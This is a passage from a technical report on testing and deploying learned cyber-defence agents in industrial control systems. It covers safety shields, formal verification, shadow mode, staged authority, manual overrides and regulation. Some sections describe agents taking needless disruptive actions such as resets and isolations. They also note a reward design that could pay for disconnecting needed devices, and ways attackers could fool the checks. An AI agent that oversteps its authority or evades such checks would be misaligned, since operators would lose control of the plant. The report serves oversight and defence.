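BALLAST had no violations in 50 half-hour runs, which puts the 95% upper bound on its violation rate at 5.8% per run. If the true rate were that high, the shield would let through about 1,000 violations a year. RL-MTD had violations in five of its 50 runs, but the difference between five and zero could be due to chance ($p = 0.056$). The difference in deviation from the set point (0.048 for BALLAST and 0.920 for RL-MTD) is much better established. All of these runs used a simulated process and an emulated network, not the physical testbed.

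The fallback controller needs the same scrutiny as the shield. It should not depend on the PLC that the agent may be resetting. For a tank, it could be a level switch wired directly to the inlet valve, which works even if every computer has failed. The fallback action can also be wrong for the process. Closing the inlet keeps a tank from overflowing, but shutting off a boiler's feedwater may cause it to overheat.

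### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves that a rule holds in every situation a model allows. Proving this would be very hard for the agent's neural network but much easier for a shield that consists of a table of permitted actions. The proof then covers any agent whose actions must pass through that shield.

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, verified the defence of a five-host network. Their rule requires that at least three hosts stay in operation and that the database and its backup are never both compromised or destroyed. The method works backwards from failure:

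1. Mark every state in which the rule is already broken.
2. Add each state in which the attacker has at least one move into a marked state.
3. Add each state in which every move the defender could make leads to a marked state.
4. Repeat until no new states appear.

If the starting state remains unmarked, the defender can uphold the rule forever against every attack the model allows, and the shield permits only moves that stay within the unmarked states. If the starting state is marked, no defence can guarantee that the rule will hold. Of the 150,000 states, 100,000 broke the rule from the outset, and the procedure marked another 26,270. The starting state was among the remaining 23,730, so a defence exists.

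This look-ahead catches traps that checking only the next action would miss. Suppose a plant has two HMIs and a rule that one must stay connected. The agent isolates the first after a false alert, and an intruder then takes over the second. The agent must now either break the rule by isolating the second HMI or leave the intruder in control. A shield that had worked backwards from this situation would have blocked the first isolation or searched for a move that avoided the trap.

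The proof depends on Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, in which the attacker and defender take turns, every action has a known result, and both can see the full state. A real defender can only estimate where the intruder is. The model also grows quickly. With five possible conditions per host, ten hosts would give about 469 million states. A plant could instead verify a smaller set of rules about equipment it can observe directly, such as never resetting a PLC while its pump is changing speed.

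Following the rule doesn't guarantee a good defence either. Hsain and Almuhammadi trained attackers and defenders within the shield on several network layouts. An average of 80.7% of hosts stayed clean in one layout but only 22.7% in another, although both had passed verification. Testers therefore still need the measures of intrusion and lost control from the earlier trials.

When a complete model is unavailable, developers can estimate the risk of each action and block those above a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in small grid worlds where an agent can slip into lava. A few violations remained at thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) learns its shield from data and accepts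 a new version only after a certification test. A plant should require a similar test whenever someone replaces a pump or changes a PLC program, because the old shield may no longer fit the process.

### When the shield's readings are false

A shield that relies on the operators' screens can approve a dangerous action if an intruder has falsified the readings shown there. Some of its readings should therefore come from a source the intruder cannot easily alter, such as a flow meter wired to a separate recorder. The shield also needs data on the operating mode and on whether its last command took effect. Otherwise it may treat a PLC that is still restarting as ready.

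BALLAST compares the reported tank level with the flow of water. If the inlet valve lets in 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the outlet pump is off, the volume should rise at that rate. If the reported level stays steady, the discrepancy is 2.5, above the threshold of 0.35. If the twin's output matches the level sensor despite such a discrepancy, the shield treats the readings as manipulated, keeps the current addresses and alerts an operator. If the twin's output suddenly stops matching the sensors while the water balance is correct, the shield treats the twin as the probable source of the error.

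Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tested these checks by corrupting 10% of the records used to retrain the twin. The corrupted twin approved an unsafe action in 78.5% of trials without the checks and in 12.1% with them. The checks do not cover an attacker who falsifies the levels and the command records together so that the water balance still looks right. A patient attacker could also stay below the threshold. Understating the rise by 0.3 cubic metres an hour would hide 0.6 cubic metres of water after two hours.

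False readings can also mislead the people evaluating an agent. *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, Salaorni's 2021–22 master's thesis, used DHALSIM, which simulates a water network's pipes and tanks together with its controllers and communications. The agent switched two pumps on and off while an attacker falsified the tank levels for 18 hours at a time. In the tests with low water demand, the agent's score normally fell because the tanks were close to overflowing. When the attacker reported both tanks as nearly empty, the score rose quickly because the program calculated it from those false levels. Testers should always calculate harm from the simulator's true state.

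A second agent trained with attacks and received a perfect signal whenever an attack was under way. At the lowest demand, its measured supply was 95.3% of the water requested, against 86.4% for the first agent, and its overflow risk was low. But Salaorni observed that it seemed to ignore the attacks and mostly ran one pump at a time. The signal may therefore have contributed little, and with only 50 simulated weeks of training per agent, some of the difference could be due to chance.

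### The evidence for ADS-OT

ADS-OT, which Ghanem published in October 2026, uses a learned strategy to propose changes such as closer monitoring, stricter logins or decoy files, based on an estimate of the attack. A separate shield checks whether each proposal meets plant constraints and change-control rules, has the necessary approvals, and could be reversed by staff. If a proposal fails, the plant either keeps its current settings or only increases passive monitoring. Ghanem argues that the shield should be simpler and more conservative than the strategy it checks.

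A catalogue lists each permitted action with the equipment it touches, its side effects, its maximum duration and the way to undo it. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to list, but "Block suspicious traffic" leaves open which traffic, for how long and on whose approval. Specific actions also make a shield much easier to test. With nine actions and six operating modes, a tester can try all 54 combinations, then repeat them with missing and outdated readings.

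The case study simulates a factory with 74 networked devices, including 12 PLCs, and runs 1,000 attack episodes.

| Defence | Attacks that reached the process | Average time to containment | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing static controls | 24.7% | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Stronger static controls | 13.1% | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Fixed rules that react to alerts | 7.1% | 145 minutes | 22 |
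| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 90 minutes | 11 |

The gap between 7.1% and 3.3% is too large to be chance if each figure comes from 1,000 independent episodes. ADS-OT also produced half as many false alerts as the fixed rules, which suggests that combining weak signals in a belief is useful. However, all four defences operated under the same safety constraints, so the shield's contribution cannot be determined from this comparison. The results do not include how often the shield blocked an action or whether any action disturbed production, although Ghanem recommends counting violations of safety constraints.

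The simulation also assumes reliable monitoring data and a strategy trained on representative attacks. The containment times exclude episodes in which the attack was never contained. Even the best average, 90 minutes, is much longer than the 16 minutes an AI attacker needed to reach the control zone in Booz Allen's test. The study supports trying ADS-OT on a testbed, but provides little evidence about how safe it would be in a running factory.

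### When blocking leaves an attack running

In BALLAST, blocking an action does little harm. The plant keeps its current addresses for a few more minutes, so the intruder's map of the network stays valid a little longer. Over the whole trial, 14.8% of the attacker's probes found a live address, compared with 12.4% under RL-MTD. If a shield stops the agent from isolating a hijacked HMI, however, the intruder can keep sending commands to the pumps.

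Each prohibition therefore needs an alternative. A firewall that understands the industrial protocol could block write commands from the HMI while letting readings through. Operators could still monitor the process, and someone at the equipment's local panel could take over control. If no alternative is safe, the shield should alert a person at once and state how long the process can wait. An intruder who learns that the shield forbids isolation during a start-up may attack then, so testers should include attacks timed this way.

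EAIRS, a system from the University of Málaga, has faced an attacker who resisted its responses. *Dispatching advanced and adaptive intrusion responses for IIoT-based systems* (Elicha and Lopez, December 2025) describes how it combines expert rules with reinforcement learning. The rules handle familiar alerts, while a learned agent handles unfamiliar ones and those for which the rules' usual response has repeatedly failed. The system can do nothing, restrict outgoing traffic, restrict traffic in both directions, disable password logins and freeze sessions, or stop every process not on an approved list. After a rule-based response, a recovery module waits and then restores the device's earlier settings.

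Elicha and Lopez tried EAIRS on a testbed that uses real PLCs to imitate a power-generation site. It stopped a password-guessing attack after about four minutes on average and a malware download after about 0.8 minutes. The detector missed the initial network scans and an intruder who quietly searched a device, so EAIRS did not respond to either. When an intruder began copying data out, EAIRS first restricted traffic within about half a minute. The intruder changed the firewall settings back, and EAIRS escalated until it had frozen the sessions and stopped all unapproved processes. Recovery took about seven minutes. A shield that forbade freezing sessions and stopping unapproved processes would have needed another way to stop the intruder.

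The trial is valuable because it used industrial hardware, but it did not measure the physical process. Elicha and Lopez judged recovery by processor load and network traffic, which can look normal while a turbine drifts from its set point. They also report no comparison with the expert rules alone, so the contribution of the learned part is unclear.

The reward also doesn't account for harm to the process. If no further alert arrives, an action earns 1 minus its cost, and the cost is always below 1. Disconnecting a device could therefore stop its alerts and earn a positive reward even if the plant needed the connection. The formula multiplies the result by the device's importance, but this scales gain and cost equally, so the agent has no reason to be gentler with a critical PLC. A plant repeating the trial should record levels, pressures and valve positions throughout.

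## Moving from recorded advice to action on a live SCADA system

Once an agent and its shield have passed their testbed trials, the plant's operators must decide how much the agent may do without human approval. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies, advises operators to test an AI system sufficiently elsewhere before moving it into production for further testing. It does not set out how to expand the system's authority after that.

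### Five stages of authority

Ghanem recommends that ADS-OT at first only give advice and record which recommendations operators accept. Automation then starts with passive, reversible actions, such as extra logging for a limited time. Disruptive actions still need approval unless the plant has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

The scheme below adds a silent stage before the advice stage. Its numbers are suggested for an agent that decides every 30 seconds, and an owner should adjust them according to the harm each action could do.

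| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | What to measure | When to step back | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: decisions go only to a log | The frozen agent beat the plant's playbook on an emulator and passed its testbed trials | Proposed interventions per week; missing or late inputs | Live inputs differ from those in training | OT security lead and operations manager |
| Advice: operators see the proposals | Eight weeks in shadow mode, including maintenance, with at most one needless proposal a week | Reasons for rejections; time operators spend on proposals | Needless proposals exceed the limit, or operators stop reading them | Operations manager, after consulting the shift operators |
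| Action after approval | Staff have tried each command and its reversal on the real equipment during an outage | Time to approval; wrong proposals approved in drills; effect on the process | An action has an unexpected effect, or a reversal fails | Plant manager, with the safety engineer's consent |
| Automatic low-risk actions | Six months in which operators approved nearly every proposal of that type | Delay added to control messages; actions that outlast their time limit | Any measurable effect on the process | Plant manager, with the safety engineer's consent |
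| Wider authority: named disruptive actions in named emergencies | About 300 trials of the action on similar hardware without harm; a successful drill in manual operation | Every use of the action, with a review within a day | One harmful action, or a change to the equipment involved | The executive responsible for safety |

Moving the agent up a stage should require several signatures, but any operator on shift should be able to move it down immediately, without first proving a fault. Ghanem also recommends a chart listing who is responsible and accountable for each class of action, and whom they must consult or inform.

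The plant should grant authority for each action separately. An agent could increase logging on its own while still needing approval to isolate an HMI and being able only to record its proposals to reset a PLC. Le and Stadler's water-tank agent would never reach the fourth stage, because its only harmless option is to wait. Its developers would have to add milder actions, such as recording more traffic, and retrain it.

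Approval protects the plant only if the approver examines the proposal. An operator who has seen 50 sensible proposals may accept the next one without thinking. Testers can measure this by including wrong proposals in a drill on a training console. If operators approve eight out of ten of the wrong proposals, the plant is close to automatic action, even if its procedures require approval. A screen that explains each recommendation may help operators check it. Ghanem suggests showing the main evidence behind the belief, the importance of the machine, the expected benefit and cost, and the conditions for reversing the action.

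### What shadow mode can measure

In shadow mode, the agent receives a copy of the live data, and software records what the agent would have done. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system permanent access to the network, and shadow mode can meet that advice with a one-way link. Once the agent is allowed to act, it needs a path back into the network. An intruder could use that path to reach the controllers, so opening it calls for a separate security review.

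Shadow mode is well suited to measuring false interventions, because the traffic, users and maintenance work are all real. Suppose the log shows a needless reset in 0.1% of decisions. With 2,880 decisions of 30 seconds in a day, that gives

$$0.001 \times 2{,}880 \times 7 \approx 20 \text{ needless resets per week}$$

An agent that is right in 99.9% of its decisions would still interrupt the plant almost three times a day. Its error rate would have to fall to 0.005% to cause only one needless reset a week, and to about one in a million to cause only one a year.

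The raw count of proposals can overstate how many resets the agent would make on a live system. Since the reset never happens, the agent may still classify the activity as suspicious and propose the reset again 30 seconds later. A contractor's ten-minute session could produce 20 proposals, although one real reset might have been enough. Testers should therefore count separate events as well as proposals. The log could also understate the number of resets, because a real reset could cause new alerts while machines reconnect, and those alerts could lead to a second reset.

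Le and Stadler's belief filter applies the agent's last action at every step, so if the shadow software reports a proposed reset as completed, the filter will treat an untouched workstation as clean. To prevent this, the software has to report that the agent waited.

A shadow period is also unlikely to include a real attack. If a plant suffers one serious intrusion every five years on average, a three-month period has about a 5% chance of containing one. An agent that proposes nothing for three months may be accurate, or it may have stopped receiving alerts. Testers can find out which by adding recorded attack traffic to the agent's copy of the data, never to the plant's own network, and checking whether the agent responds.

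CISA and ASD's ACSC advise comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones. With two false proposals a week and one intrusion every five years, operators would see about 520 false proposals for each real attack. They would probably stop taking the proposals seriously long before an attack came.

The effects of actions that nobody carried out remain unknown. The log cannot show whether an HMI would have reconnected after a reset, whether an operator would have switched an isolated machine back on, or whether an intruder would have found another route.

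### Why past operator decisions are a weak substitute

Plants often have years of records of how their operators responded to alerts. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how a new strategy would have performed, although somebody else chose the actions. A basic version gives more weight to episodes in which the operators acted as the agent would have:

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

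Here $G_i$ is the total cost of recorded episode $i$, $a_{i,t}$ is the action taken at step $t$, and $h_{i,t}$ is the information available at that step. The agent would have chosen that action with probability $\pi$, and the operators chose it with probability $\mu$.

Suppose the operators reset a workstation after one in 200 alerts of a certain type, while the agent would always reset it. In a record of 200 such alerts, the one reset has a weight of 200 and the other 199 cases have a weight of zero, so the estimate depends entirely on that one event. If the operators never reset the workstation, the record contains no evidence about what a reset would have done, regardless of the weights used.

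Long episodes make the problem worse. If the operators had a 95% chance of choosing the agent's action at each step, only 0.6% of 100-step records would match the agent's choices from start to finish. Operators also act on information that the log doesn't record. They may have reset the workstation only after a colleague confirmed that nobody was using it, which makes resets look safer than they would be if the agent ordered them.

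A plant can collect better data on harmless actions by randomizing them. For example, it could decide at random whether to increase logging after a minor alert and record the probability it used, which makes the weights reliable. Nobody could justify randomizing PLC resets, so evidence on resets has to come from testbeds and planned outages.

### Whether human approval is too slow

Recent evidence supports the case for more automation. According to CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), attackers are using tools driven by language models to carry out intrusions faster and on a larger scale. CISA has responded to many such incidents in the United States, including at critical infrastructure organisations. In Booz Allen's laboratory test, the fastest run reached the control zone in about 16 minutes. An on-call engineer who needs 20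 minutes to log in at night would be too late to approve a response before then.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) concludes that attackers are targeting industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. The coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and recommends that the US government support AI-enabled defences in OT. CISA's alert is the stronger evidence because it is based on incidents the agency handled, though it omits how long the intrusions took and how many reached a control system.

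CISA and ASD's ACSC, however, recommend limiting AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies gave similar advice on AI agents in general. They said organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted in TinyFish's newsletter article *Five Eyes to Enterprises*. The best experimental evidence for caution comes from the Swedish cyber range, where the disruption automated defenders caused outweighed the damage they prevented when facing the guided attacker, and human operators did far better.

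*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that minutes usually decide the outcome. Lee heads the security firm Dragos, which found that one group of attackers spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure. Dragos also found that industrial organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, against 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and well-monitored organisations are probably better prepared in other ways. Still, when containment takes days, a 20-minute wait for approval makes little difference.

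These findings are consistent because an attack can take months to prepare and minutes to carry out. Fast automatic action matters most when defenders have missed the preparation.

How long a plant can run manually also affects the choice. If staff can keep it running for days, they can disconnect a large part of the network and investigate without hurrying. There seems to be no published figure for plants in general, and the time varies widely. The Polish wind farms, for example, kept generating after they lost contact with their operators, while the water tank in the shield example would reach its limit in 200 seconds unless someone closed the inlet.

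Staffing limits manual operation too. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people. A utility with 50 unstaffed pumping stations would need over 200 people to run them all by hand. Each owner should use a drill to measure its plant's limit on manual operation.

How many false activations an automated action can be allowed depends on how long each one interrupts production. As a rough example, suppose automatically isolating an HMI would prevent one 24-hour outage every five years, saving an average of 4.8 hours a year. If each false isolation interrupts production for 15 minutes, about 19 a year would cancel the benefit. If each one triggers an eight-hour shutdown, a single false isolation a year would lose more time than the automation saves.

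As a useful compromise, CISA's alert advises organisations to designate people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident. Managers then settle in advance the difficult question of whether an HMI may go offline, and the operator on shift only has to recognise the situation and act. If the operator's response is still too slow at an unstaffed site, the owner has a specific reason to automate that one action there.

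### When the plant or the agent changes

Test results apply only to the versions of the agent and plant that were tested. When either changes, the affected actions should go back to shadow mode or advice until staff have repeated the relevant tests.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| HMIs poll the PLCs at a new interval | Packet counts shift, and the agent's belief shifts with them | Comparison of real and simulated traffic, then shadow mode |
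| New HMI or workstation | The agent has no input or action for it | Retraining and all later tests |
| New PLC firmware | The PLC takes longer to restart or reacts badly to a scan | Every command on a spare controller |
| Update to the monitoring software | Alerts arrive late or under a new name | Replay of stored attacks |
| New pump, valve or alarm limit | The shield predicts the process wrongly | All tests of the shield |
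| Report of a new attack method | The attack leaves traces the agent has never encountered | The attack in simulation, then on the emulator |
| New version of the agent | Earlier results belong to a different agent | All tests, then shadow mode beside the old version |

Gradual drift is harder to notice because it has no clear starting date, but a control chart of daily false alerts can help. If a plant normally has 29 false alerts a day and they are independent, the daily count should nearly always stay between 13 and 45, which is the average plus or minus three times its square root. Because alerts in practice come in bunches, the plant should set its limits from its own past counts. An unusually low count is also worth investigating, since a sensor may have failed or an intruder may have disabled it.

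A plant experiences too few attacks for control charts to detect drift in attackers' methods. Staff should review new incident reports on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and replay any attack that differs from those in the tests.

CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend continuously refining AI models with new OT data. For a response agent, this conflicts with validation, because every update produces an agent with no record of safe operation. A plant could update the agent only on scheduled dates and first run each new version in shadow mode beside the old one. Staff would then examine cases where the two versions' outputs differ.

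The plant should store the frozen copy of each version with its shield rules and a description of the plant it was tested on. Each log entry should include the version number. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the AI system's identity in the logs should differ from those of people and other machines. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if the plant still matches the description stored with that version. For example, if staff replaced a controller in March, a version from January may not suit the new one.

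Vendors can also change an agent without the plant's involvement, so the contract should give owners the right to refuse updates. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators control when AI features are on or off, and that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

### Undoing actions and overriding the agent

Switching the agent off does not undo its actions. A firewall rule that isolates an HMI stays in force after the agent's computer loses power, so every command needs a tested reversal that staff can carry out themselves. A timer in the firewall could remove the rule after the maximum duration listed in Ghanem's action catalogue. This would restore the operators' view if the agent fails, but it could also let the intruder back in. For an HMI that may still be compromised, the timer should alert a person instead of removing the rule.

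The manual override has to work when the network is down, including when the agent has cut it. A stop button on an HMI is useless if the agent has isolated that HMI. A hard-wired switch in the control room could disconnect the agent's command link, and local panels let staff operate pumps and valves directly. Staff also need printed instructions and local passwords that work without the central account server.

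A planned outage is a good time to practise working without the agent. Staff disconnect the agent and the control network, then time how long they take to regain control of each part of the process. Every shift should take part, because heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, as CISA and ASD's ACSC warn.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an AI agent resumes activity. After an emergency stop at a plant, staff should therefore find out why the agent acted wrongly, check that its commands cannot bypass the shield, and then restart it in shadow mode.

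### What official documents require or advise

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82) and the IEC 62443 series of international industrial security standards cover the ordinary protections that should be in place before an agent is deployed. Ghanem uses both as a baseline and follows IEC 62443 in dividing the case-study factory into zones connected by controlled links. The NIST guide's advice to consider how automatic intrusion prevention could affect OT applies equally to a learned agent. But neither the guide nor the standards set a test for learned response strategies.

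The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC comes closest, since it covers machine learning and AI agents in OT. This voluntary guidance recommends that owners define thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI systems, but it gives no values and no number of trials. According to the guidance, existing AI standards mostly concern office-type IT, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards of industrial environments. Its overview of AI uses covers both IT and OT systems but mentions autonomous defence only at the business-network levels of the Purdue model.

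The ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are also voluntary. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. The practices describe agents that typically contain a generative model, and Le and Stadler's small neural network is not one.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that break limits set by its operator. A needless reset within the agent's authority would probably not qualify, although it could stop production. The related idea of a near-miss is more useful, because a plant could record a near-miss every time the shield blocks a dangerous command. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident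 response, as future work.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, treats AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in running critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. However, Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this group.

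The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this exclusion to a system that monitors grid networks for threats, alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent in shadow mode fits that description well, but the status of an agent that resets PLCs is less clear, even if its only purpose is cybersecurity, because it does not run independently of the control systems.

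It is also hard to tell whether advice counts as high-risk. The Commission lists anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions on functions such as grid shutdown, but treats a similar system as not high-risk when a human operator checks the anomalies. An agent that recommends stopping a PLC could resemble either. A learned shield may be more likely to count as high-risk than the agent it supervises. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the safety functions in the Commission's draft guidelines include preventing physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure, which a shield that keeps a tank from overflowing arguably does.

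The Act has a second route to high-risk status, which could also affect factories. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that this route applies when an AI system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the draft guidance identifies AI used for cybersecurity as potentially covered by this route. An agent built into a machine could therefore still be high-risk despite the cybersecurity exclusion for critical infrastructure.

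Under the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, the rules for critical infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament briefing, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). Providers that follow the Act's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published. It covers quality management at AI providers, so an owner whose agent counts as high-risk would still have to decide how to test the response strategy itself.
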